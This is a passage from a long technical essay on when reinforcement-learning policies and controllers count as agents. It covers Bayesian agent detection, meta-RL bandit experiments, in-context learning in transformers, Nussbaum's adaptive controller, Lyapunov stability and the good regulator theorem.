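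For the agent description, suppose that the observer considers three goals: to keep the room at the setpoint, to make it as hot as possible, and to make it as cold as possible. The system takes the best action for its goal with some unknown reliability r, again with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. If the goal is the setpoint, all ten actions were right, and the average of r¹⁰ is 1/11. For either of the other goals, five actions were right and five were wrong, and the average of r⁵(1 − r)⁵ is 1/2772. The average over the three goals is M_g = 0.0305. Therefore

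P(agent | behaviour) = 0.0305 / (0.0278 + 0.0305) = 0.52

Orseau and colleagues put the thermostat on the "knife edge" for this reason. The rule "if the temperature is below the setting, start heating" and the goal "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple, so small changes in the observer's assumptions can change the result. If the list has six goals and five of them fit as badly as the two above, the probability falls to 0.36.

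Now suppose the ten correct actions came one in each of ten different situations. Each action depends on a separate entry in the table, so the table predicts them no better than guessing, and M_d is (1/2)¹⁰, about 0.001. A single goal still covers all ten. If M_g stays the same, the probability of an agent rises to 0.97.

AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program before AlphaZero, is roughly in this position. Its policy network can play at a high level without tree search, by responding directly to the board. Orseau and colleagues point out that a mechanical description of the network would be mostly a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win at the game of go" is very short. They conclude that an entirely reactive system can strongly invite the intentional stance. Turner, who reserves "agentic" for policies that plan, would need to know what the network computes before using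 the word.

But the short description is useful only to someone who can tell which moves are good. An observer who can't play Go would learn little about the next move from hearing that the network wants to win. The result also depends on the observer's computing power. In the most general version of their method, Orseau and colleagues give longer descriptions less weight. An agent can be described as a device by including a complete planning program in the description. This adds the same length for every agent, so the device description can never be worse by more than that fixed amount. However, running such a planner might take an enormous amount of time, so they suggest penalising slow descriptions as well as long ones. An observer with unlimited time, like Dennett's Martian, would gain less from describing an agent by its goals.

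### Experiments on a grid

Orseau and colleagues tested the method on a triangle that moves around a small grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. Described as a device, the triangle follows a rule that determines each move from its last move and the contents of the cell ahead, and more than 10¹⁴ such rules are possible. Described as an agent, it heads for one of the balloons and sometimes makes mistakes. The middle columns of the table give the negative logarithm of each probability, so a lower number means a better prediction.

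| Path of the triangle | Device | Agent | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | almost 0 |
| straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | 0.999 |
| to a balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | almost 1 |
| at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | 0.08 |

For the straight path, the difference of 6.85 gives odds of e^6.85, or about 940 to 1, in favour of an agent. The longer path still counts as an agent's because it leads to a balloon that is hard to reach. In another test, the triangle set off towards one balloon and then turned towards a different one. The device description fitted better if the observer assumed a single goal, but the agent description fitted better if the observer allowed for an occasional change of goal. One limitation of the method is that it has to choose one description even when neither fits well. This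 happens with the random path, for which it gives a device a probability of 92%.

Kenton and colleagues, who proposed the causal definition of an agent, made two criticisms of this approach. One is that very simple behaviour can't be compressed, so describing it in terms of a goal can't improve on describing it directly. When a system makes a single choice between two actions, each description gives that choice a probability of 1/2. The result stays at 0.5 even if a person made the choice after long thought.

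The other criticism is that the approach counts accidental optimality as agency. In the grid experiments, the experimenter could prescribe the triangle's moves, so a triangle with no goal of its own could score 0.999. So could a clockwork toy that happened to point at the balloon. Moving the balloon and repeating the trial would distinguish the toy from something that seeks balloons. Bayes' rule can be applied to the result of such a trial, but the method does not require the observer to run one, whereas the causal definition depends on changes of this kind.

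In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett puts a different restriction on goal-based descriptions. He considers an animal that seeks food in many ways, in response to different sensory inputs. The mechanisms behind these behaviours may share nothing that they don't also share with behaviours unrelated to food. If so, only the goal unites them, and mentioning it helps us understand and predict them in a way that physiology can't. An ordinary thermostat's goal adds no such unity, because one switch is behind everything it does. This explains why the thermostat is such a weak case, but it doesn't separate planners from other trained policies. If a policy were made of many unrelated reflexes, all of which training kept because they led to reward, only the goal would unite those reflexes too.

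### Four choices behind the word "agent"

Abel and colleagues argue that no one can measure a system's agency without first making several choices. They start from a definition that Barandiaran and colleagues proposed in 2009, in which an agent has a boundary separating it from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour in pursuit of that goal. Abel and colleagues claim that each condition depends on a choice by the observer, and they call the four choices a reference frame.

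An example from the physicist Niels Bohr illustrates the boundary between agent and environment. A person holds a stick, which can count as part of the person or part of the surroundings. The same problem comes up in RL when a program uses a neural network to process its observations. One could draw the boundary around the whole network and its random-number generator, or around only the last few layers. Quantities such as the optimal policy can change with the boundary.

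To illustrate the source of action, they contrast a bird flapping its wings with a wall that falls when a wrecking ball hits it. The wall moves, but the energy came from the ball and its operator. Settling harder cases requires a causal model, and the result depends on which variables the modeler includes.

Goals are the most difficult condition, because every system with outputs fits some goal. An observer could say that a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° has the goal of setting it to 20°, or that a rock has the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. The same problem arises mathematically in RL, where every policy is optimal under a reward function that is always zero, so no record of behaviour can rule that function out. Observers therefore need some other principle, such as a preference for simple or useful explanations, to decide which goals are meaningful. Whether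 a system meets the last condition, adaptation, depends on which changes in behaviour observers count.

Abel and colleagues describe these choices as arbitrary. They also say that their argument is purely philosophical and that a mathematical definition of a reference frame is still to come. Having to choose doesn't show that all choices are equally good. A car's measured speed depends on the reference frame, but whether it hits another car doesn't. Abel and colleagues suggest that one might choose frames by how well they predict or explain, which is Dennett's standard.

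### Two boundaries around a policy

In RL, the most important choice is usually whether the boundary includes the learner, the part of the training process that changes the policy. Suppose the heated room has the rule u = −0.618x and a learner is still running.

| Choice | Boundary around the policy | Boundary around policy and learner |
|---|---|---|
| What is inside | the rule | the rule, the cost estimates and the update procedure |
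| Source of action | the rule sets the pump, but its gain came from outside | the system sets both the pump and the gain |
| Goal | keep the room at the setpoint | keep the total cost low |
| Adaptation | a new pump setting for each temperature | a new gain when the pump's effect changes |

If someone reverses the pump, the learner may change the rule to u = +0.618x. With the narrow boundary, the learner is part of the environment and has changed the policy from outside, while with the wide boundary, the system has adapted. Two observers who disagree about which account is correct will still expect the same temperatures if both know how the learner works, so in this case their disagreement is verbal.

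### What the descriptions predict in new situations

*Grokking the Intentional Stance*, a forum post about AI safety, recommends that researchers stop discussing whether AI systems will "be agents" and instead debate how far it makes sense to treat them as agents. Demski similarly suggested that selection and control might be two ways of analysing a system. This is sensible advice about the word "agent", as long as researchers also specify the situations in which the description has to work, because two descriptions can both fit everything a policy has done so far but imply different future behaviour.

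The thermostat shows how quickly they can separate. After ten readings, the probability of an agent was 0.52. Suppose someone then replaces the heater with an air conditioner on the same switch and records five more readings. Each time, the room is too cold and the thermostat turns the air conditioner on. The device description still fits well, since there are now ten "on" actions in a cold room and five "off" actions in a warm one, so M_d = 1/11 × 1/6 = 0.015. An agent that wants the room at its setpoint and knows about the air conditioner has made five mistakes in fifteen actions, which gives a probability of 1/48,048. The other two goals happen to give the same figure, so the probability of an agent drops from 0.52 to 0.001.

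The goal-based description can still fit the thermostat's behavior if we assume that the thermostat wants a warm room but falsely believes that the switch heats it. Orseau and colleagues allow for agents that begin with an imperfect model of their environment and learn from experience, but such an agent would try something else after the first mistake or two. If the false belief never changes, however cold the room becomes, the goal-based description makes the same predictions as the simple rule and takes longer to state.

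McCarthy's short list avoids this problem because none of the three beliefs he attributes to the thermostat is about what the switch does. Bennett is less cautious in summarizing Dennett's thermostat, and includes the thought that closing the switch is the way to raise the temperature. Anyone who seriously believed the thermostat had that thought might expect it to give the thought up when the evidence went against it.

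AlphaGo's policy network would probably mislead people in the same way. In ordinary games, "it wants to win" describes its play very well, even in positions nobody has seen before. But suppose two players agree that the side with less territory wins. If the frozen network receives only the board position, it can't take account of the new rule and would presumably keep playing good moves for the old game. A program that could search every game to its end under the new rule would play for less territory from its first move.

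## Does a trained policy learn while it runs, or only react?

A policy with memory, unlike AlphaGo's policy network, might discover that a game's rules have changed, because it can compare what it did with what happened next. In 2020, AI safety researchers argued over whether this counts as learning. The argument began with experiments in which DeepMind researchers trained networks on thousands of small gambling problems and then froze their parameters. The networks still did better on each new problem the longer they played.

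### The ball-tracking argument

The problems were bandits, in which a player chooses among options, called "arms", whose payouts are unknown at first. A good player therefore tries several arms before settling on one. Some readers saw the frozen networks as evidence of mesa-optimisation, because one learning algorithm seemed to have produced another.

A critic replied that this was basic RL theory. If a policy can't observe everything that matters, the best action depends on what it has observed so far, so successful training will produce a policy that uses its history. The critic compared this to a network playing Pong, which moves its paddle based on where the ball is. The critic argued that people call the bandit policy a learner mainly because computer scientists already had "learning algorithms" for bandits. The critic was willing to use the word but didn't find the result surprising.

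Another commenter thought a very simple rule might be enough, such as usually choosing whichever option had given the best reward in the last ten steps and occasionally picking one at random. The network receives its previous reward as an input, so the reward is another observation, like the ball.

In Pong, a few frames show where the ball is and how it is moving, and the controls work the same way in every game. In a bandit problem, the policy has to use its observations to find out what its own actions do. In terms of Kenton and colleagues' causal models, the Pong policy responds to events, while the bandit policy responds to a mechanism. If someone swapped "up" and "down" on the paddle, a policy that only tracked the ball would keep missing it, however many points it lost.

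Demski proposed a spectrum from "just learning the task" to "learning to learn", with no sharp line between them and Pong near the first end. In his weather example, if rain always lasts exactly two days, a predictor can learn this as a fact and expect a second wet day after the first. If the length of wet spells drifts over time, a good predictor has to estimate it from recent weather, so its forecasts improve as it sees more rain, even though its parameters stay the same. If there are enough patterns like this to account for, a good model of the weather starts to resemble a general learning procedure.

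It can be hard to place a language model on this spectrum. When a prompt lists the capitals of France, England and Spain and then asks about Germany, a model answers "Berlin" more reliably than without the list. But the model already had that fact from training, and the examples only indicated which kind of question to answer. Participants in the discussion called this "locating" a task rather than learning it. Demski thought the difference mattered for safety because a system that only locates tasks is limited by its training, while one that learns as it runs could acquire abilities that nobody tested.

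There is also reason to expect training to move policies along the spectrum. Training can change the parameters only after a reward arrives, and each change is usually small. If a task requires the policy to find something out and use it within one short episode, these changes come too late, so the policy itself has to learn while it runs.

### Bandits with frozen parameters

*Learning to reinforcement learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016) reports the early DeepMind experiments. They used a small recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next. In each episode the network played a new two-armed bandit for 100 pulls, with payout probabilities drawn at random between 0 and 1. Before each pull, it received its last action, the resulting reward and the number of the pull. After 20,000 episodes, the researchers set the learning rate to zero and tested the network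 on 300 new bandits.

They measured regret, which is the expected reward lost by not always choosing the better arm. The frozen network had lower regret than two standard algorithms, Thompson sampling and UCB, but higher regret than the Gittins index, which is optimal for this problem. When they removed the reward from the network's inputs, the network did no better than chance. The published curves average the best 5 of 100 training configurations, so they show what this training can achieve and may overstate what it usually achieves.

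Duan, Schulman and colleagues ran similar experiments at around the same time and published the scores in *RL²* (2016). The table gives the average total reward for three of their nine settings. The ε-greedy method usually chooses the arm with the best average so far but occasionally chooses at random, so it is close to the commenter's simple rule.

| Pulls | Arms | Random choice | ε-greedy | UCB | Gittins index | Frozen network |
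|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 5.0 | 6.6 | 6.7 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 100 | 10 | 49.9 | 77.4 | 82.4 | 82.8 | 83.5 |
| 500 | 50 | 249.6 | 413.6 | 457.6 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

With 10 pulls, nearly any sensible rule does equally well, so we can't tell from the score what the network is doing. With 100 pulls, the network clearly beats the simple rule. It can slightly outscore the Gittins index because Duan and colleagues used approximations of that method, which is designed for an unlimited number of pulls. In the longest and hardest setting, the network scores well below the Gittins index. Duan and colleagues then trained the same kind of network to imitate the Gittins strategy, and it did as well as the strategy it imitated. The network could therefore carry out a better strategy than the one RL had found.

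Wang and colleagues also designed a bandit in which exploring means giving up immediate reward. One of ten arms gives a reward of 5 and the other nine give 1. An eleventh arm gives between 0.1 and 1, and the amount reveals which arm gives 5. With five pulls, searching the ten arms one by one yields an average total of 11, while starting with the eleventh yields 20.55. The network learned to start with the eleventh, while Thompson sampling searched for the best arm directly. However, the informative arm was in the same place in every episode, so a policy needs only the rule "pull arm 11, then pull the arm it indicates", which is close to simply reacting to an observation.

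In a more demanding test of memory, the network saw two photographs per trial, and the same one earned a reward throughout an episode. Successful networks always chose correctly from the second trial onwards, even with photographs not in the training set. Training could not have taught the network which of these new photographs was right, so it must have stored something about the right one during the episode. However, only 43% of training runs with the better of two designs reached this level.

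*Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick, 2018) describes a trained network, with its parameters frozen, on a task where payouts changed quickly in some periods and slowly in others. Like people, the network gave more weight to recent results when payouts were changing quickly. Its effective learning rates were orders of magnitude larger than the learning rate of 0.00005 used to train it. The learning procedure it carried out in its memory therefore differed greatly from the one that had trained it.

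The researchers call this meta-RL, because training with one learning procedure produces a second, specialised one. In the 2016 experiments, networks trained on pairs of arms whose payout probabilities always added up to 1 learned to treat a loss on one arm as evidence that the other was more likely to pay out. On independent arms, they did worse than networks trained on independent arms, because they relied on a link between the arms that was no longer there.

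### Learning in a language model's context

Language models can use their context in a similar way. In *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained models to play a game three times in a row under the same hidden conditions, such as the same maze, with the record of earlier attempts kept in context. The reward is the number of successful attempts, so using the first attempt to gather information can increase the total reward.

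The training games were rock-paper-scissors, Minesweeper, Hangman, Wordle and Blackjack. The test games were a maze and Mastermind, in which the player deduces a hidden sequence from feedback on each guess. Lin and colleagues report that Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on the test games after this training. It did much better than with ordinary RL training, and the gains were larger in larger models.

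This is better evidence of learning to learn than the bandit results, since the model had not trained on the test games. But three attempts at two games is a short test, and Mastermind is a lot like Wordle. The training may have taught the model a habit of using feedback to narrow down possibilities, which it then applied to a new game. That would fall somewhere in the middle of Demski's spectrum.

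### What happens in the memory?

Good scores don't show how a network learns, so Wang and colleagues investigated this in 2016 with a task from neuroscience. Action A usually leads to state 1 and action B to state 2, but each leads to the other state a quarter of the time. One state gives a reward 90% of the time and the other 10%, and the network has to learn which state is which.

When the trained network chose B, reached state 1 by chance and got a reward, it tended to switch to A, which was more likely to lead back to state 1. A policy that repeats rewarded actions would have chosen B again. Neuroscientists usually interpret this pattern as planning with a model, although Wang and colleagues had used a model-free training algorithm. They cautioned that other interpretations were possible. Since A and B led to each state with fixed probabilities, training could have stored the rule "if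 state 1 is rewarded, choose A" in the network. The network would then need to infer which state is rewarded, but it wouldn't need to predict where each action leads.

Fang and Rajan (2025), in *From Memories to Maps*, examined the internal workings of a small transformer. They trained it to predict the best next move from any position in a new maze, given a record of random exploration there. In a five-by-five grid, it usually went straight to the goal after the goal had appeared once in the record. When the record contained only a roundabout route, it took a shortcut in over 60% of tests.

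Fang and Rajan found that when the transformer chose a move, it mostly used its records of squares near its own position and near the goal. Planning a route at that moment would require its records of the squares in between, but it still chose correctly when they blocked its access to those records. They concluded that it had worked out where each square was on the grid, and then moved in the direction of the goal. In branching mazes, it seemed to mark the records of squares on the path to the goal, then go back towards the entrance if its position was not among them.

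They describe this as neither standard model-free nor standard model-based RL. Marking a path in advance accomplishes some of what planning does, but the marking is finished before the transformer has to choose. Their findings don't settle what networks trained by RL do, because this transformer learned from correct answers and never chose which parts of the maze to explore.

Mathematicians have approached the question from the other direction, by showing which learning algorithms a transformer could run. *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a transformer in which each layer performs one round of temporal-difference learning on the record in its context:

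w ← w + Σ (R + γ w·φ′ − w·φ) φ

Here φ describes a state, φ′ describes the next one, and w converts a description into an estimated value. The quantity in brackets is the TD error from Q-learning, without the choice between actions. Only w changes from layer to layer, while the network's parameters stay fixed.

For example, suppose the context records a room going from cold to cool with no reward, and then from cool to warm, where the episode ends with a reward of 1. All value estimates start at zero, and γ is 0.9. The first layer raises the value of "cool" to 1, and the second layer uses this to raise the value of "cold" to 0.9. In this construction, information about a reward moves back one step per layer, so a network with few layers can't learn about distant rewards in a single pass.

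Liang and Lai (2026), in *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement*, show that a transformer can also run algorithms that improve a policy. When they trained transformers to imitate such an algorithm on small random problems, the trained parameters matched those they had derived. Their proof uses linear attention, a simplified version of the mechanism transformers use to combine information from different parts of the context. *Beyond Linear Attention* (2026) makes the same claim for softmax attention, the usual kind in language models.

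These results show that a frozen transformer can run an RL algorithm, but they are much weaker evidence about what an ordinary language model does. Liang and Lai's networks learned the algorithm because their training required it. Similarly, an earlier claim that transformers learn from examples by a kind of gradient descent held exactly for a single linear layer on simple regression problems, but less well for softmax transformers.

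### Optimal learning as a fixed rule

The ball-tracking argument is easier to assess on a problem small enough to solve completely, such as a two-armed bandit where the player has two pulls. One arm gives a reward of 1 with a known probability of 0.55. The other gives a reward of 1 with an unknown probability, and before any pulls, every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely.

The unknown arm's estimated probability of paying starts at 1/2. After s successes and f failures, it is (s + 1)/(s + f + 2), so one success raises it to 2/3 and one failure lowers it to 1/3. If the player tries the unknown arm first, a success makes it worth another pull, while a failure sends the player back to the known arm. The expected total is

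0.5 + (0.5 × 2/3) + (0.5 × 0.55) = 1.108

Using the known arm twice is worth only 1.100. The unknown arm costs 0.05 on the first pull, on average, but what the player learns from it is worth 0.058 on the second. The whole optimal strategy fits into a table:

| Pulls left | Result so far | Estimate for the unknown arm | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | none | 1/2 | unknown arm |
| 1 | it paid | 2/3 | unknown arm |
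| 1 | it didn't pay | 1/3 | known arm |

This is a fixed rule, like a thermostat's, but it acts on the player's belief about the unknown arm instead of on the temperature. The player updates that belief by Bayes' rule after each result, and the belief and the number of pulls left determine the next action. Information is more useful when more pulls remain. The unknown arm is the better first choice if the known arm's expected reward is below 0.50 with one pull left, 0.556 with two, and 0.591 with three.

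According to *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019), the memory of a network well trained by meta-RL tracks the facts about its history that the optimal strategy depends on. For a bandit, these are the numbers of successes and failures on each arm.

The critic was therefore right that a learning policy and a ball-tracking policy have the same form. Both estimate something they can't fully observe and act on the estimate, but the best possible learner does this too.

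How a network stores the rule still matters. A player of the two-armed, 100-pull bandit can face more than four million combinations of successes and failures. Wang and colleagues' network had only 48 memory units, so it could not have kept a separate entry for each one. It must have had a more compact way to update its estimates, even if that only approximated Bayes' rule. The three-row table is enough for the two-pull problem, so perfect play there is not evidence of a general ability to learn.

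### How control engineers deal with unknown systems

Control engineers faced the same problem decades before meta-RL, and they have several ways to handle a system whose behaviour may change. The simplest is gain scheduling. An aircraft's control surfaces have more effect at high speed, so an autopilot can measure the airspeed and look up a suitable gain in a table. Its response to an error changes during the flight, but it cannot discover that an entry in the table is wrong. The autopilot is much like the Pong policy, except that it responds to airspeed instead of the ball.

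A self-tuning regulator estimates how the system works from measurements, then computes a control rule as if the estimate were correct. Karl Johan Åström and Björn Wittenmark published an influential version in 1973. Suppose the heated room's deviation after one step is x + bu, where b is 1 for an ordinary pump and −1 for a reversed one. The regulator starts with an estimate of 1 for b. If the room is 5 degrees too cold, it sets u to 3.1 degrees of heating, but a reversed pump cools the room instead, leaving it 8.1 degrees too cold. The regulator divides the change in temperature by u, finds that b is −1, and switches to u = +0.618x. On the next step, the deviation shrinks to 3.1 degrees.

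However, a self-tuning regulator may never gather the information it needs. If its estimate of b is zero, the regulator leaves the pump off because the pump appears to have no effect, so it never gets a measurement that could correct the estimate. In the two-pull bandit, a player who acts as if the estimates were correct makes a similar mistake by choosing the known arm twice, because 0.55 is more than 0.50.

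Around 1960, the Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum described controllers that avoid this mistake. He called the problem dual control, because each action both steers the system and reveals something about it. The optimal dual controller is a fixed function of its beliefs, as in the bandit table. Engineers can rarely compute it, since the number of possible beliefs grows enormously in realistic problems. One can view meta-RL as approximating such a controller by trial and error, without a guarantee that the result is optimal.

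### Nussbaum's controller

In 1983, the mathematician Roger Nussbaum showed that a controller can stabilise a simple system without knowing in which direction its actuator works, and without estimating it. Some engineers had conjectured that this was impossible for a smooth control rule. In a later and simpler version, applied to a room that changes continuously, the system and controller are

dx/dt = bu

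u = k² cos(k) x

dk/dt = x²

The first line describes the room, where b is 1 or −1. The other two are the whole controller, and k is its only memory. It starts at zero and grows as long as the room is away from its setpoint. As k grows, the gain k² cos(k) alternates between positive and negative in ever larger swings. Eventually the gain has the right sign and is strong enough to bring the room to its setpoint, and then k stops growing.

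The proof takes only a few lines. The quantity x²/2 changes at a rate of x(dx/dt), which is bk² cos(k) times dk/dt. For a room that starts 5 degrees too cold, integrating this gives

x²/2 = 12.5 + b(k² sin k + 2k cos k − 2 sin k)

The expression in brackets swings further and further above and below zero as k increases, so the right-hand side must reach zero at some value of k, whether b is 1 or −1. Since x² can't be negative, k can't go past that value. As k approaches it, the deviation shrinks to zero.

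With an ordinary pump, the room first cools slightly, to 5.1 degrees below the setpoint, then warms up as the gain settles at −11.6. With a reversed pump, the deviation first falls to 4.9 degrees, then rises to 8.1 before disappearing, and the gain settles at +39.5. If someone reverses the ordinary pump after the room has settled, any slight disturbance grows to about 3.9 degrees before the controller recovers. Reversing it again produces a deviation of about 12 degrees, because the swings in gain have become larger. If heat leaks out steadily, however, the deviation never quite reaches zero, so k keeps growing until the gain has the wrong sign again.

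### Is a short equation that adapts an agent?

Nussbaum's controller can adapt when someone reverses its heater, which an ordinary thermostat can't do. Nobody retrains it or tells it about the change, and its formula stays the same. This is a good reason to call it an agent by the test that Kenton and colleagues apply to thermostats.

It clearly fails the tests that require planning or search. It doesn't predict the temperature or compare possible actions. It also doesn't work out which way the pump operates. In the reversed room, it starts by pushing in the right direction and the temperature improves, but it then changes direction anyway because k has reached the point where the cosine becomes negative. Miehling and colleagues would exclude it because their definition of functional agency requires a model of outcomes.

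The two-line equation predicts where the temperature ends up and that the controller doesn't stick with a direction that works. Describing the controller as wanting a warm room and trying the opposite whenever its efforts fail is barely shorter. That description gives a fair idea of where the temperature ends up, but it wrongly predicts that the controller sticks with a direction that works.

A system can therefore adapt at runtime without planning, as Nussbaum's controller does. It can also plan without adapting, as a program does when it searches through pump settings using a fixed, incorrect model. A frozen network that learns from its context does more than react, but it may or may not plan.

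Unlike the trained networks, the controller also has a proof, which covers both directions of the pump and extends to any fixed, nonzero strength. For a network trained by meta-RL, researchers have only its results on the problems they tried. Performance can fall quickly on a slightly different family of problems, as it did for the networks that expected linked arms.

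## What control theory can prove about learned controllers

Nussbaum proved that his controller settles the room's temperature from any starting point. Engineers would like similar guarantees for learned controllers, because a policy that succeeds in ten thousand simulated trials may still fail in the next one. Theorists have also tried to prove that any controller that regulates its surroundings well must contain a model of them. If they are right, a capable policy already has one of the things it needs to plan.

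### Stability and Lyapunov functions

A state is an equilibrium if a system that reaches it stays there. The equilibrium is stable if a system that starts close enough to it stays close, and asymptotically stable if the system also converges to it. The region of attraction is the set of starting states from which the system converges to the equilibrium. For the heated room under the rule u = −0.618x, this region includes every temperature.

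Most real systems have limits. Suppose a chemical reaction in a tank speeds up as it warms, so that each step multiplies any deviation by 1.2, and the pump can add or remove at most one degree per step:

x′ = 1.2x + u, with u between −1 and 1

The controller follows the rule u = −0.7x up to the pump's limit. If the tank starts 4.9 degrees above its setpoint, it cools to 4.88 degrees above and eventually reaches the setpoint. If it starts 5.1 degrees above, it warms to 5.12 and keeps getting hotter, because the reaction adds more heat than the pump can remove. The region of attraction is everything within 5 degrees of the setpoint. Developers who trained and tested a policy only within 4 degrees would see it succeed every time and would not learn that it fails beyond 5.

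Engineers usually prove stability with a Lyapunov function, named after the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov. This is a function V of the state that is zero at the equilibrium, positive everywhere else, and smaller after every step, like the height of a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl. For the heated room, V = x² works, and the check takes one line:

V(x′) = (x − 0.618x)² = 0.146x², which is less than x² unless x is already 0

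The same function certifies the tank only within 5 degrees of its setpoint.

The room's lowest achievable total cost, 1.618x², is also a Lyapunov function, because it falls at each step by exactly the cost of that step. Many RL programs estimate this quantity with a value function, but the estimate alone doesn't prove stability, because it is rarely exact and discounting can break the argument even when it is. For example, if the tank's pump has no limit, effort counts ten times as much as discomfort, and the discount factor is 0.5, the optimal rule is about u = −0.144x. Under this rule, the deviation grows by 5.6% per step. The costs also grow, but each step counts half as much as the one before, so stopping the growth would raise the discounted total.

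### Why deep policies resist proof

In their survey *Reinforcement learning for control*, Buşoniu, de Bruin and colleagues (2018) argued that stability proofs were scarce because AI researchers pursue reward, while control engineers pursue stability. They called stable RL "effectively an open area". Researchers have since proved stability in some cases, mostly by restricting the policy or the plant.

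The room's one-line inequality covers every temperature at once because the rule and the room are both linear. A deep network has no comparably short formula, so a proof has to show that V falls at each of infinitely many states. Checking a sample leaves gaps, and a grid with ten values for each of 20 state variables has 10²⁰ points. The proof also needs an accurate description of the plant, but developers often choose RL because they don't have one.

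Training can make a stable controller unstable. The heated room is stable only for gains between 0 and 2, so a single update that moves the gain from 0.5 to 2.1 makes every deviation grow by 10% per step. *MAD* (Furieri, Shenoy and colleagues, 2025) cites a result that REINFORCE can destabilise even linear quadratic problems unless someone chooses the step size case by case. It adds that a randomly initialised network may be unstable from the start, which can disrupt learning. In many applications, engineers therefore use conventional methods to keep the machine stable and add RL to improve its performance.

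### Building stability into the policy

Furieri and colleagues make this division of labour part of the policy. Their "magnitude and direction" policies have the form

u_t = |M_t + a_t| · D_t

The first factor sets the size of the action. M_t responds to past disturbances and fades as they fade, and a_t is an extra term that depends on the starting state and also fades. The second factor, D_t, sets the direction and can be the output of any neural network that takes the current state as input, provided that the length of D_t never exceeds 1.

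The proof requires the plant to be stable before the policy acts, either on its own or because an engineer has stabilised it. In such a plant, deviations die out if the inputs and disturbances do. The size of the action fades by construction, and multiplying it by a number no larger than 1 can't prevent that, whatever the network has learned.

For example, suppose a leaky room loses half its deviation at each step, and an open door makes it 4 degrees too cold. The policy may use at most 2 degrees of heating or cooling in the first step, 1 in the second, 0.5 in the third, and so on. If a badly trained network always cools the room as much as it can, the deviation over the next five steps is 4, 3, 2, 1.25 and 0.75 degrees. With no controller, it would have been 2, 1 and 0.5 degrees after the first three. The room still returns to its setpoint even though the network has made things worse, so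 stability is a much weaker property than good performance.

The perfectly insulated room from earlier sections doesn't qualify, since even a short burst of heat changes its temperature permanently. An engineer would have to add a simple controller first. The policy also needs a model of the plant to infer past disturbances. Without a model, it has less freedom in setting the magnitude but can still adjust the direction in response to the measured state. In simulations, Furieri and colleagues trained such policies with a standard deep RL algorithm and report that they handled unseen scenarios as well as ordinary neural policies did.

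A different kind of guarantee limits regret, the extra cost compared with the best policy in some class, chosen with hindsight. A controller can therefore have low regret and still perform badly if every policy in the class does. Chen, Minasyan and colleagues (2023) proved the first such bound for policies made of deep networks in *Regret Guarantees for Online Deep Control*. The dynamics must be linear, though they may vary over time, and the costs must be convex, or bowl-shaped. The main result also assumes that deviations die out without any control, although an appendix relaxes this to systems that a controller could stabilise. In the learning theorem behind the result, halving the guaranteed average regret takes about four times as many rounds and a network 64 times as wide.

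### Q-learning as a system to be stabilised

Control theory can also be applied to the outer loop. Varga, Kulcsár and Haghir Chehreghani (2023), in *Deep Q-learning*, describe Q-learning with a neural network as a system whose state consists of two estimates. Q₁ is the value of the action just taken, and Q₂ is the value of the best action at the next state. Apart from an error term, which covers everything the simple model omits, they change during training according to

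dQ₁/dt = Θ₁(r + γQ₂ − Q₁)

dQ₂/dt = Θ₂(r + γQ₂ − Q₁)

The quantity in brackets is the familiar TD error. Θ₁ measures how strongly an update moves the estimate it is meant to correct, and Θ₂ how far the same update spills over into the next state's estimate. If the reward and both Θs stay fixed, subtracting the first equation from γ times the second shows how the TD error e changes:

de/dt = −(Θ₁ − γΘ₂)e

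The error shrinks if Θ₁ is greater than γΘ₂ and grows if it is smaller. A lookup table has a separate entry for each state, so Θ₂ is zero and the error shrinks. A neural network shares parameters between states, so Θ₂ can be above zero. With γ = 0.9 and Θ₁ = 1, the error still shrinks when Θ₂ is 0.5, but it grows when Θ₂ is 1.2 because the target rises faster than the estimate.

Programmers usually keep learning stable by computing the target from an older copy of the network and training on past experiences in random order. Varga and colleagues instead design a feedback controller that stabilizes learning by adding fictitious rewards. In three standard simulated tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart, their best version could learn faster and score higher than a common form of deep Q-learning, depending on the task. Their model assumes very wide networks and small learning rates.

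Stable learning doesn't ensure a stable controller, however, as Bradtke's runaway heater showed.

### Reading a trained policy's dynamics

Engineers can also use control theory to describe a policy for which they have no proof. In *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Model Behavior via Koopman with Control*, Redman (2026) records the states and actions of a trained policy and fits a linear model to them:

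z_{t+1} = Az_t + Bu_t

Here z is an expanded description of the state that includes several recent states, so that a linear equation can follow nonlinear motion. The largest eigenvalue of A shows how quickly the slowest-fading pattern in the motion dies out, or whether it grows. A second measure, controllability, shows in how many independent directions the actions can push the state.

Redman trained 25 policies with each of two RL algorithms to balance a pole on a cart. With one algorithm, the reward barely changed during the first 1,000 rounds of training, but both measures improved towards the end of that period. With further training, the reward began to rise and was much higher by round 1,600, so the measures had improved before the reward did. More stable motion wasn't always better, though. In a task where the policy has to swing a two-link arm above a line, the better policies produced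 less stable, more transient motion.

These measures describe the policy and its environment together. For recurrent networks, Redman cites a related method, InputDSA, which researchers have used to compare the internal activity of networks trained by RL. Neither method proves how a policy will behave in states it hasn't visited. The fit can also be ambiguous. If the heated room's controller always sets u = −0.618x, the true equation x′ = x + u and the false one x′ = 0.382x fit the data equally well, even though the pump has no effect in the second. The actions have to vary for the data to distinguish the two equations, as they did in Bradtke's learning program.

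### The good regulator theorem

In 1970 the cyberneticians Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, which people often cite as proof that successful control requires a world model. The theorem itself is about a regulator that observes the state of a system and takes one action. The state and the action together produce an outcome. A regulator is good if it makes the outcome as predictable as possible, as measured by the entropy −Σ p(z) log p(z), which is zero when the same outcome z always occurs.

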